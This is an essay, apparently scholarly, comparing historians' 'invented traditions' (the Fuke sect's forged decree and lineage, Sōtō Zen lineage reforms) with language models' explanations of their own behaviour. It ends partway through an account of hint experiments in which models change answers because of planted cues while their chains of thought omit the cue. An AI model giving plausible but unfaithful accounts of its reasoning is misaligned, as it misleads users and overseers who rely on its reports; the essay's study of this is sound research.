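# Invented traditions and AI self-explanation: whether a model's stated reasons track the causes of its behaviour

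## What an invented tradition is, and what counts as the cause of a model's behaviour

An invented tradition is a practice whose claimed continuity with the distant past is largely made up. Historians use the term for royal ceremonies, national costumes, martial arts and religious rites that are much younger than they look. People who practise them often believe the false history because they learned it from someone else.

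Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pick up habits during training. When a user asks about one of these habits, the model gives a reason that may sound sensible but have nothing to do with how the habit arose. Whether this resembles what people do when they claim a false history for a practice depends partly on how strictly we apply the historians' term "invented tradition", and partly on what we mean by the "cause" of a model's behaviour.

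### Hobsbawm's definition

The British historian Eric Hobsbawm gave the concept of an invented tradition its standard form in his introduction to Hobsbawm and Ranger's essay collection *The Invention of Tradition* (1983). He defines it as a set of rule-bound ritual or symbolic practices that instil values and norms by repetition. Repetition already suggests continuity with the past, and where they can, people also link the practices to a suitable period of history. In an invented tradition, this continuity is "largely factitious". Hobsbawm's opening example is the pageantry of the British monarchy, which looks ancient but took its modern form in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

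In the sense needed for the comparison with AI, an invented tradition is a practice for which somebody supplies a history or a reason that is not the real one. A new chess club is not an invented tradition if nobody pretends that it is ancient. Hobsbawm's own use of the term is somewhat broader. He includes the royal Christmas broadcast, which began in 1932, because a practice can build up a past of its own by recurring every year.

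Hobsbawm distinguishes tradition from custom and from routine. Custom, unlike tradition, can change if each change looks compatible with precedent. In his example, what judges do is custom, while their wigs and robes are tradition. Routine differs from both because its purpose is technical. Riders wear hard hats to protect their heads, and an army will readily switch to a better helmet, but nobody redesigns the fox-hunter's costume to make it safer. The less practical use an object has, the more symbolic weight it tends to carry. The spurs on a cavalry officer's dress uniform, for example, matter more as symbols once there are no horses.

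Most of a language model's habits look more like routines than rituals, and the reasons models give are usually practical, with no appeal to ancestors. The closest parallel in Hobsbawm's essay may therefore be his brief mention of some liberal Jews who defend the ban on pork by arguing that the ancient Hebrews adopted it for hygiene. The practice is old, but this defence of it is modern and practical, and Hobsbawm takes the need for it as a sign that the tradition has weakened.

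### A pattern in four steps

Hobsbawm lays down no sequence of stages. The cases that bear most closely on AI nonetheless tend to follow one:

1. A practice exists, for whatever reason.
2. A new rule or a new authority threatens it.
3. Its defenders supply a pedigree that makes the practice acceptable.
4. People forget the original reason, and the pedigree becomes the explanation that everyone gives.

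The closest example Hobsbawm gives is of British workers who defended rights they had only recently won as "the custom of the trade". He classes this as custom rather than invented tradition, so the pattern is an extension of his idea.

Japan offers good examples of invented tradition. In *Mirror of Modernity*, edited by the historian Stephen Vlastos, sixteen scholars examine supposedly age-old Japanese practices, from judo to labour management, and find them largely modern. There are also older cases, such as the flute-playing monks of the Fuke sect. *Dharma Transmission Rituals in Sōtō Zen Buddhism* (Licha, 2016) describes another. In medieval Sōtō Zen, a Japanese Buddhist school, a monk took on a new lineage of teachers each time he became abbot of a new temple. Between 1608 and 1615 the military government forced every Buddhist school into a centralised structure, and the arrival of a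 Chinese master whom the government favoured made the Japanese practice look unorthodox. Reformers wanted each monk to keep his own teacher's lineage for life. The compromise, which entered government regulations in 1703, gave the monk one permanent certificate from his teacher but let him keep collecting two other documents at each new temple. One of these now counted as the record of a separate lineage, that of the Buddhist precepts.

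So the temple-based habit survived under a new description. The reformers presented the rituals that went with their model as a return to the way the school's founder, Dōgen, had received the teaching from his Chinese master, and Licha calls the result an invented tradition in Hobsbawm's sense. The fourth step, forgetting, did not follow at once, because it takes time and needs people who did not witness the change. A monk from a rival faction attacked the reformers for lacking the correct oral teachings, and even an ally disputed part of their account.

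A language model may do something similar with a *retained behaviour*, which it learned in training and continues after the rules or circumstances have changed. When asked about the behaviour, the model gives a *stated reason* that fits the present rules. We can judge whether that reason gives the behaviour a false history only if we know where the behaviour came from.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

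A language model is a neural network that turns input text into output text using a very large set of connection strengths, called weights. Its habits mostly come from training, which adjusts the weights, rather than from rules written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* outlines the stages of training.

In pre-training, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material over weeks or months, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the base model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded kinds of output more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or come from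 automatic checks where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and computer code.

A reward is only a number that makes the model more likely to repeat whatever behaviour was rewarded. It includes no statement of what the developer wanted or why.

Many recent models also write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube" and then fits each line of the riddle to that answer, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee. A model with a chain of thought compares a pencil, a candle and coffee beans before settling on the coffee bean. Because this reasoning comes before the answer, it looks more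 like the route to the answer than the sugar-cube explanation, which looks like an excuse made afterwards. But coming first does not prove that the reasoning led to the answer.

### Two causes for one short answer

Developers have good reason to train models to be brief, since long outputs are slow and expensive. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of the methods, describes the simplest: among several correct answers to the same question, the shorter ones get the higher reward. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, use a more flexible scheme, which amounts to

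score = task reward − λ × cost of length,

where the training procedure keeps adjusting λ, the weight on length, to balance brevity against performance. On mathematical problems their method cut the length of outputs by more than half, and the models solved as many problems as before or more.

Suppose a model with this kind of training gives a three-sentence answer and adds that it is being brief "to save your time". Two things might count as the cause of the brevity. The *training cause* is the data or reward that gave the model the behaviour. The *in-run cause* is the computation inside the model that produces the behaviour on this occasion. The stated reason can be right or wrong about each.

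| What the reward tracked in training | What shortens this particular answer | "To save your time" is |
|---|---|---|
| The number of words, to cut the computing bill | A fixed tendency to stop early, whoever is asking | wrong about both causes |
| The judgement of human raters who found long answers a waste of their time | A fixed tendency to stop early, whoever is asking | right about the training cause only |
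| The number of words, to cut the computing bill | The user's remark that a train leaves in five minutes | right about the in-run cause only |
| The judgement of human raters who found long answers a waste of their time | The user's remark that a train leaves in five minutes | right about both causes |

The user sees the same sentence in all four cases. An experimenter could learn something about the in-run cause by deleting the remark about the train and checking whether the answer gets longer. The experimenter would learn nothing about the training cause this way, and would need the training records or some substitute to study it.

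Liu and colleagues mention delay as well as computing cost among the drawbacks of long outputs. A developer might penalise length partly so that users wait less. The explanation "to save your time" would then be right about the developer's motive, even though the reward depended only on word count. That motive is one step further back than the training cause, and the two are easy to confuse.

Biologists have long distinguished several kinds of explanation for a behaviour. The ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen named four: its mechanism, its development in the individual, its function and its evolutionary history. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) applies them to machines. Mechanism is how a system generates a behaviour in a given environment, and development is how the system acquired it, for example through the engineers' choice of training data. *Multilevel Interpretability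 Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same four to research on the internal workings of AI models. It places the incentives that shaped a system under evolution, which is roughly where the developer's motive belongs. The explanations complement each other, as when Rahwan and colleagues note that fully understanding a bird's song requires knowing both how it was learned and how it evolved.

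Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, draws a similar distinction between triggering causes, which come just before an effect and regularly bring it about, and structuring causes, which explain why that trigger has that effect. When a room cools and the heating comes on, the triggering cause is the drop in temperature, and the structuring cause is the earlier wiring of the thermostat, which made a drop in temperature turn the heating on. Training is a structuring cause. The in-run cause matches a triggering cause less closely, because the trigger of a model's answer is the user's message, while the in-run cause is everything the network does with that message.

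OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of its models to a cause in training. The models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, and the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff later noticed that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". They compared outputs from reinforcement learning and found that the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit then spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because developers reused the model's own outputs as fine-tuning examples.

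GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had found the cause of the goblin references. It launched without the Nerdy personality but still talked about goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool. The model had retained a behaviour whose origin is now known. If a user had asked GPT-5.5 why it mentioned a goblin, it might well have given an answer about vivid imagery. To be right about the training cause, the answer would have had to mention a reward for a personality that this model did not offer. The audit of rewards does not establish what inside the network triggers a mention of goblins in one reply and not in the next.

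### Faithful and plausible reasons

Researchers who study AI explanations call a reason *faithful* if it gets the in-run cause right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people. Either can occur without the other. In the worst case they describe, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how the model arrived at it.

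The distinction also applies to chains of thought. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that the written steps may be a valid way to reach the answer without being how the model computed it, and that they may leave out factors that influenced the answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) accepts that models' explanations may be unrelated to the computation behind a decision, but treats this as a fault that further training might fix.

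Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation seems right does not help, since that measures plausibility. They find that the existing tests rely on assumptions. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The short answers above show how this can fail, since a model that reacts to the user's hurry and a model that always stops early may produce identical text for a hurried user. Another is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, which justifies deleting the remark about the train and watching the result. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model with the same input can give different answers, and different explanations, from one run to the next. Six years after Jacovi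 and Goldberg, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because indirect tests can give different results across tasks and models.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think we should ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a case where it fails.

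None of this concerns the training cause. A model's report that it shortened an answer because of the train might be perfectly faithful, even though a penalty on every word during training had made the model so ready to shorten answers.

### Lying, confabulating and justifying

Someone who gives a reason that didn't cause her behaviour may be lying, confabulating or justifying. Suppose a call-centre worker hurries because her manager times every call against a quota, but she tells a customer that she is keeping the call short to save him time. If she knows that the quota is the reason and wants him to think otherwise, she is lying. If the quota shaped her habits years ago and she now sincerely believes that she hurries out of consideration, she is *confabulating*, which means giving a false account of her own reasons without realising that it is made up. She may instead be *justifying* the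 short call, which means telling the customer what is good about it without meaning to report what caused it. In that case she could also mention the quota without contradicting herself.

People often justify themselves, and this is a legitimate way of explaining. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists justification and persuasion among the purposes of human explanation, alongside teaching, checking someone's understanding and assigning blame. With an invented tradition, a forger may lie about a practice's age, his successors may repeat the story in good faith, and a later defender may use it to justify the practice, caring less about whether the story is true than about whether the practice deserves to continue.

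It is even harder to tell from a language model's words alone whether an explanation is a lie, a confabulation or a justification, because there is no agreed way to say what a model believes or intends. We can still partly distinguish lies from confabulations by the information involved. A lie would at least require the network to hold information about the real cause and produce a conflicting account anyway. If no such information reaches the explanation, confabulation is the better description. If the model is justifying a short answer by saying that short answers save this user time, what matters is whether they do. Learning that training included a length penalty would be no reason to withdraw that justification.

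## How Japanese priests gave old practices new pedigrees

The Fuke sect was a group of Japanese Zen monks who played the *shakuhachi*, an end-blown bamboo flute. They called themselves *komusō*, "monks of emptiness", begged from door to door and hid their faces under hats shaped like upturned baskets. By the end of the eighteenth century, the sect claimed privileges under a decree dated 1614 and traced its line of teachers back through China to the Buddha. Historians now regard both the decree and the lineage as fabrications. The sect's history involves a forger, followers who believed him, and later admirers who valued the story whether or not it was true.

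In *Komusō and "Shakuhachi-Zen"*, Deeg (2007) reconstructs how the sect acquired them. He builds on a 1977 article by the American Japanologist James Sanford and quotes Sanford's verdict that the usual picture of an ancient Zen sect with Chinese roots is "almost wholly false".

### From straw mats to emptiness

Around 1330 the essayist Yoshida Kenkō described ragged mendicants called *boroboro*, who broke their vows and fought constantly. In one of his stories, a boroboro interrupts a prayer meeting to look for the man who killed his master. The killer doesn't want to disturb the ceremony, so the two go down to a dry riverbed and stab each other to death. Nobody in the story plays a flute, and the prayers are to Amida, the Buddha of the Pure Land schools, which suggests that these men had nothing to do with Zen.

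The flute appears in a collection of poems about trades, compiled before 1539. One describes the *komosō*, or "straw-mat monk", who plays the shakuhachi at the doors of rich and poor, and the commentary adds that such men "are of no other use". In 1621 the Confucian scholar Hayashi Razan wrote that the boroboro and the straw-mat monks were the same kind of people, but he was writing three centuries after Kenkō.

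According to Linder's *Deconstructing Tradition in Japanese Music* (2012), scholars who gave up the Chinese legend in the early twentieth century replaced it with a native origin and portrayed the boroboro and straw-mat monks as devout Buddhists, probably for social and political reasons. Deeg accepts that the later monks descend from these beggars, but they hardly seem devout in the texts he quotes. We can safely say only that by the sixteenth century people in Japan were begging with flutes and had no visible connection with Zen.

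Their name then became more respectable, changing by one vowel from *komosō* to *komusō*, which can be written with the characters for "emptiness" and "nothingness", both Buddhist ideas. A writer in about 1614 used a mocking spelling that reads "old monk who is no monk". The earliest respectable spelling Deeg finds is in a music primer of 1664.

### The story of the empty bell

A Zen school bases its authority on its lineage, a chain of masters, each taught by an earlier one, that should reach back to the Buddha. *Zen Buddhism during the Tokugawa Period* (Mohr, 1994) treats lineage and identity as central to relations among the Zen sects under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868. Flute players who wanted to count as a Zen school therefore needed a lineage, and they found one in the *Kyotaku denki*, the "Traditional Report of the Empty Bell".

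The story starts in ninth-century China with an eccentric monk called Puhua, or Fuke in Japanese, who walks the streets ringing a bell. A layman named Zhang Bo asks to become his follower. Puhua refuses, so Zhang cuts a bamboo flute and imitates the bell on it. His family hands the tune down for sixteen generations. Around 1250 Kakushin, a Japanese monk studying in China, learns the tune and takes it home. His sixth successor in Japan is Kusunoki Masakatsu, a samurai who disappeared after a failed revolt in 1399. In the *Denki* he reappears as a flute-playing beggar named Kyomu, "emptiness", and the monks take their name from him. Kakushin's sixteenth successor is Ton'ō, the supposed author of the *Denki*.

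Some of these people existed. Puhua is a minor character in the *Record of Linji*, a collection about the Chinese master Linji (Rinzai in Japanese), after whom the Rinzai school is named. Linji gives him a coffin, and Puhua carries it around town announcing that he is about to die. He puts off his death for three days, until the crowd loses interest. On the fourth day he climbs into the coffin and gets a passer-by to nail it shut. When the townspeople open it, they find no body and hear his bell fading away. He rings a bell in these stories but never plays a flute, and he isn't a patriarch in the *Record* or any other Zen source.

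Kakushin (1207–1298) studied in China under a famous master, but Deeg finds no trace in Kakushin's writings of the events or people in the *Denki*. Ton'ō is unknown outside the *Denki*. The list of the Zhang family skips the fifteenth generation, and the sixteen Japanese generations look like a copy of the sixteen Chinese ones. The basket hat that Kusunoki supposedly introduced around 1400 does not appear until the mid-eighteenth century.

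Deeg's best evidence against an old link between Puhua and the flute comes from the Zen monk Ikkyū (1394–1481). Ikkyū was a wandering monk of the Rinzai school who played the shakuhachi and wrote poems about both the flute and Puhua, whom he admired. If flute players had already claimed Puhua as their founder, Ikkyū would surely have mentioned it, but he never does. The forger also left Ikkyū out of the sect's ancestry, though he would have made an excellent ancestor and was far better documented than anyone in the Zhang family.

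The legend's origin is harder to date. The *Denki* supposedly dates from the 1620s. Deeg puts its compilation between 1765 and 1770 and its oldest surviving version in 1781, while Sanford dates that version to 1779. The notes to *The Effect of Meiji Government Policy on Traditional Japanese Music* (2014) list an edition printed in Kyoto in 1795. These dates are all compatible if the text circulated in manuscript before anyone printed it.

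Deeg goes further and argues that nobody used Puhua's name before the *Denki*. His own footnotes make this doubtful. One cites a dictionary from around 1500 that equates the straw-mat monks with "Fuke", which Deeg takes as a remark about their odd behaviour. Another quotes the primer of 1664, whose author had heard that Kakushin was the ancestor of the flute players but said this could not be proved. Linder dates the legend to the late seventeenth century. The *Denki* probably turned a story people had been telling for a century or more into a proper Zen genealogy, with names and numbered generations.

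### The decree of 1614

The sect also treasured a decree in which Tokugawa Ieyasu, the founder of the ruling dynasty, supposedly gave the monks their privileges. They could travel anywhere, carry swords, and ride ferries and enter theatres and sumō tournaments for free. Only samurai could join the sect, and its monks answered to their own main temples or to the government's office for religious affairs.

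No original exists. The surviving copies have eight, eleven, seventeen or twenty articles, and Sanford remarks that there are "rather too many, in fact". The oldest copy that Deeg can date is the one the sect's two main temples sent to the government in 1792. When the government asked again in 1846, the temples supplied a longer text and a note saying that the originals had burned in temple fires in 1703 and 1707.

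But a forged decree must have existed well before 1792, because the scholar Arai Hakuseki, who died in 1725, had doubted its authenticity over irregularities in its language and history. Some modern accounts date the forgery to about 1680.

The government's papers on the monks begin in 1677. They set out how the main temples were to be run, stressed the restrictions on membership and recognised the two temples as the heads of the organisation. *History of the Komusō*, an overview on a website for shakuhachi players, also dates the first official recognition to 1677 and adds that it brought the monks real privileges. If that is right and the forgery dates from about 1680, the forger took privileges the monks had only just gained, backdated them sixty years and attributed them to the most prestigious source available.

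Deeg suggests that the government asked for the decree in 1792 because the *Denki*, published a year earlier, had made such large claims for the sect. The dates do not support this well, since nothing else he cites puts its publication in 1791 and the printed edition is from 1795. Officials may have seen a manuscript or had other reasons to question the monks' papers.

### Who gained from the pedigree

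*Sankyoku Magazine and the Invention of the Shakuhachi as Religious Instrument* (Gillan 2021) calls the *Denki* a probable forgery by the Fuke sect. Linder also attributes the legend to the monks, while Deeg suspects the people around them. By the late eighteenth century, wealthy townspeople were learning the shakuhachi in music schools with loose ties to the temples. The most important of these schools took its name from Kurosawa Kinko, who became the teacher at both main temples in 1768. Later heads of the school were not fully ordained monks and mostly taught laypeople.

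The sect's rules admitted only samurai, which was a problem for such people, but the *Denki* could help them. In it, Puhua never accepts Zhang Bo as a disciple, yet the teaching passes through Zhang's descendants, all of them laymen, and a layman teaches the monk Kakushin. Four of Kakushin's Japanese pupils are "householders". So many laymen would be strange in a lineage that monks wrote for themselves, but they suit merchants who wanted to play sacred music.

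The lists of pieces that players learned support the same conclusion. A notebook ascribed to Kinko lists three basic pieces for 1728, one with a title meaning something like "exhaling soul of truth". "Empty Bell", the oldest piece according to the *Denki*, appears in a list from 1732 that Deeg distrusts and then in one from between 1789 and 1818. Both titles contain the sounds *kyorei*, written with different characters, so the piece may have got a better name through a change of spelling, as the monks did.

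Temples could gain as well. Myōanji, the sect's temple in Kyoto, had been subordinate to one of the two head temples. In 1767 it won recognition as a branch of Kōkokuji, which Kakushin had founded, and gained more independence. Deeg dates the compilation of the *Denki* to a period that includes that year. Myōanji's case shows that a connection with Kakushin could benefit a temple at the time, though it doesn't identify the forger.

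### What happened when a ban came

The forgeries gave the sect privileges and standing, but there is no sign that they were a response to a ban on begging or on the flute. Serious restrictions came later. In 1847 the shogunate withdrew privileges from the monks after years of complaints about their behaviour. The new Meiji government abolished the sect by decree in 1871, though some accounts loosely date its end to the fall of the shogunate in 1867–68. The government made the monks ordinary citizens and offered to sell the temples to their former residents. Begging was illegal for the next decade.

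The flute players petitioned the government to let them teach the shakuhachi as a secular instrument, rather than offering another genealogy. The practice survived because they dropped the religious claim. Around 1890, a year after Japan introduced freedom of religion, an association at Myōanji took up the sect's legacy and revived the religious version. Its members still wear the old costume on public occasions.

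Deeg complains that almost everyone who has written about the sect says the government suppressed it because the monks had spied for the shoguns. He finds no direct source for this, and thinks the government acted against the sect late and fairly mildly compared with what other Buddhists suffered. Myōanji had even supported the emperor's side. But the story was useful to the new shakuhachi schools, which had to explain why the state had abolished the sect. It let them blame the monks' decadence while still presenting themselves as heirs to the sect's music.

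### Exposure and repetition

In 1917 Oda Tokunō's dictionary of Buddhism pointed out that Puhua strikes a bell in the old texts but never blows a flute, and that Kakushin's biographers never mention him playing one. Oda seems not to have known the *Denki*. Nakatsuka Chikuzen's research in the 1930s showed that both the decree and the genealogy were spurious.

The flute's religious reputation was growing in these same years. Gillan examined 208 articles about the shakuhachi in *Sankyoku*, a Japanese music magazine published from 1921 to 1944, excluding those mainly about the sect's history. He found that 87 mention Buddhism and 85 mention spiritual training. One frequent contributor, Tani Kyōchiku, had received a Zen riddle from a well-known Rinzai master in 1909. He travelled as a komusō and in 1931 reached the Buddhist holy places of India, playing his flute along the way.

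Gillan uses this material to dispute Deeg's claim that the shakuhachi has never had the spiritual associations in Japan that Westerners give it. Gillan clearly has the stronger case for the twentieth century. He is more cautious about the shogunate's time, and he too reports a lack of concrete evidence that monks then used the flute in ritual. So people who play the shakuhachi as a spiritual exercise today are taking part in a real tradition at least a century old, though it does not go back to ninth-century China.

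Many reference works kept repeating the legend after it was exposed. The 1986 edition of the *Kōjien*, a standard Japanese dictionary, names Puhua as the sect's founder and credits Kakushin with bringing it to Japan in 1254. A large dictionary of Buddhism retells the whole legend and lists the *Denki* among its historical sources. Western handbooks copied an early French missionary's dictionary, which cites no sources.

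Current introductions vary in how much of the legend they present as fact. *The Fuke School of Buddhism, Shakuhachi, and Komuso*, a tourist text from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, states as fact that Kakushin brought back flute scores from China and founded the school in the thirteenth century. Kyoto Journal's *Shakuhachi and Zenga* says that modern players can trace their lineage to Puhua. The University of Pittsburgh's *A Brief History of the Shakuhachi* presents the decree of 1614 as genuine, but qualifies the tale of Puhua and the flute with "allegedly". Players may be better informed. *The Legend of the Kyotaku* (2024), on a blog about the monks' flute music, calls the tale a "myth of origin".

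These writers may all be honest. Someone who looks up the sect in a good dictionary and repeats what it says has done nothing wrong, and the error persists because few people have a reason to look further.

### Sōtō Zen and the two lineages

The monks of the much larger Sōtō school had an old custom of changing lineage with each temple, and they found a way to keep it without forging a document. Licha explains that the custom protected property and influence, whatever else it meant to the monks. The post of abbot at an important temple rotated among monks from its branch temples, and each new abbot took on the temple's lineage, so no temple could fall into the hands of a rival faction.

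The shogunate placed all Sōtō temples under two head temples, which left the smaller lineages with little power. Manzan Dōhaku (1635–1715) led the reformers who then attacked the custom itself.

Under the compromise of 1703, a monk kept the same certificate of succession for life but went on collecting two other documents, a "bloodline" and a "great matter", which interprets Zen teachings in a diagram. In a submission to the government, the reformers explained that the certificate recorded the transmission of the teaching, while the bloodline recorded the transmission of the precepts, the moral rules that a Buddhist undertakes to follow.

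Licha points out that the two lineages were identical when a monk first received them. Both ran from the Buddha to the monk, and they diverged only as he moved from temple to temple. The reformers' explanation may itself have been altered later. The submission has no date, and another scholar suspects that the chronicler who preserved it, a monk born in 1669, embellished it.

Manzan also built the distinction into a ceremony. When one abbot of Eiheiji, a head temple, passed his authority to the next in 1686, the new abbot received the precepts in a separate rite but the certificate and the bloodline together. In Manzan's version, the candidate offers incense in the halls for five days. At nightfall on the sixth, he receives the precepts, presumably with the bloodline, and later that night he receives the teaching and its certificate.

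The reformers were partly right to claim that they were returning to the practice of their founder, Dōgen. Manzan most likely used a precepts ceremony that Dōgen had written and that Manzan's teacher had revived after long neglect. But Licha finds that the systematic use of two lineages grew out of medieval Sōtō practice and is only indirectly connected with Dōgen. Joining an authentic old text to a new procedure could evidently produce a better pedigree than the *Denki*'s.

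Manzan's examples of the ancient precept ritual include Dōgen performing it for Kakushin, the Rinzai monk whom the flute players also claimed. Kakushin had studied in China and moved among several schools, so more than one of them could make use of his history.

Manzan seems to have had little respect for the documents that preserved the old custom, and he dismissed both the bloodline and the great matter as medieval forgeries. His fellow reformer Menzan Zuihō rejected this, arguing that Manzan belonged to the wrong faction and lacked the oral teachings needed to judge. The compromise therefore rested on documents whose worth the reformers disagreed about.

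Licha applies the term "invented tradition" to the reformers' new ceremony, not to the abbots who kept collecting a temple's papers under a description that the new rule allowed. A language model that keeps a habit from training and explains it in terms of its present rules is more like the abbots. But the abbots' new description was part of the bargain that produced the rule, so nobody had to think of an excuse afterwards.

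### Two practices with exemptions

Clergy of Jōdo Shin, a Pure Land school, had permission to marry and passed their temples on to their sons, while the Tokugawa government punished monks of most other schools for relations with women. A regulation of 1665 barred women from living in temples but made an exception where married clergy were customary. The school could also cite the precedent of its founder Shinran (1173–1263), who really had married, and religious stories added prestige to that precedent. In one, the bodhisattva Kannon promised him in a dream to become the woman with whom he would break his vow. A later legend, which historians doubt, made his wife the daughter of a powerful regent.

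At the Suwa shrine in central Japan, hunters offered deer and other game to the god. Buddhism condemns killing, and in 1212 the shogunate prohibited hunting with hawks, but it exempted the hawks that provided Suwa's offerings. The shrine's defenders argued that animals whose karma had run out would soon die even if a hunter let them go, and that by entering a human body as food they could reach enlightenment together with the person who ate them. This argument justifies the hunt without giving it a false history. Anyone who accepted it could still say openly that people hunted at Suwa because the god received game.

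### How well the cases fit

The table compares the four cases with the four steps set out earlier.

| Case | Existing practice | Threat from a new rule or authority | New pedigree | Original reason forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuke sect | Yes: begging with a flute, by the sixteenth century | Weak: official supervision, but no known ban before the forgeries | Yes: a forged decree and a largely fictitious lineage | Widely, though doubts began by 1725 and research exposed the forgeries in the 1930s |
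| Sōtō Zen | Yes: a new lineage with each temple | Yes: centralisation, then the reform that became law in 1703 | Partly: the old custom got a new label, and the new ceremony got the ancient origin | Not at first, since rivals and allies disputed the reformers' account |
| Jōdo Shin marriage | Yes: married clergy since the founder | Slight: the law that bound other schools made an exception | Partly: legends around a real precedent | No: the founder's marriage remained the accepted reason |
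| Suwa hunting | Yes: offerings of game | Yes, but with an exemption | No: a religious argument in place of a history | No: the offerings remained the stated purpose |

The Fuke sect's forgeries were the most blatant and their origins the most thoroughly forgotten, but the sect faced the weakest threat. Although the pressure on Sōtō Zen is well documented, the people who lived through the change knew what had happened and argued about it. No single case shows the full sequence of a ban, a genealogy forged to escape it, and descendants who believed the forgery.

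## The view that models make up their reasons after the fact

On one view, a language model first produces an answer and then makes up a reason that would make the answer sensible, leaving out the answer's actual causes. Whoever wrote the Fuke genealogy worked in the same order, inventing a history for monks who already played the flute. Much of the view's appeal comes from psychology, where experimenters have found people doing the same thing.

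### People who misreport what moved them

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one experiment, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which the experimenters had chosen to influence answers in a later task. For example, learning "ocean–moon" was meant to make a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such cues doubled the average frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason for an answer. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

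In another study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested that it had influenced their choice, almost everyone denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this situation consult a theory about what normally causes such choices, and report whatever cause seems plausible. Their best evidence comes from a study in which 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, where a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students got a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the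 impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect, so those who had read it probably weren't relying on introspection.

The theory also explains why people so often get their reasons right. The real cause is usually obvious, so a plausible guess will be correct.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to go wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. They also concede that a student who credited his mother's detergent may have named a more important cause than the word pair. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stockings misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might know that the right-hand pair seemed better to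 her without knowing why.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The word-pair study also shows the cue's effect only on average, so nobody can say that the cue made any particular student answer "Tide". Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the face the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

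In 354 such trials, participants noticed the switch immediately only 46 times, or 13%. When the experimenters also counted every suspicion that participants voiced later, the figure rose to no more than 26%. Participants did no better when the two faces looked less alike.

Independent raters found that people defended these non-choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde, so that feature cannot have caused their choice. Others mentioned a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face, so they had kept some memory of their original choice. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a switch.

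The researchers named the effect choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues presented their work as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's. They wrote that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but that no empirical research programme was continuing its work.

Choice blindness is a clear case of confabulation, and it happens within seconds, whereas the Fuke legend took generations to become established. However, the experimenter led participants to believe they had chosen a face they had not, so they only had to invent the reason.

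Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, applies both lines of research to language models. Wang warns that models' plausible accounts of human decisions may miss the real source, and the same worry applies to their accounts of themselves. Models learn how explanations sound from human-written text, and if Nisbett and Wilson are right, many of the explanations in that text are plausible guesses.

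### Planting a cue and checking the reasoning for it

Researchers test models with a method similar to the word-pair study. They add a cue to the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue. The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they used cues such as an answer attributed to an authority, or worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

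Young's own experiment shows the procedure step by step:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question with no hint.
2. It gets the same question again with a hint pointing to a wrong option, which the experimenter has picked at random. The hint may say that a Stanford professor favours option C, or it may be a line of fake metadata giving C as the answer.
3. If the model switches to C, the experimenter counts the hint as having influenced it.
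4. For these cases only, another language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

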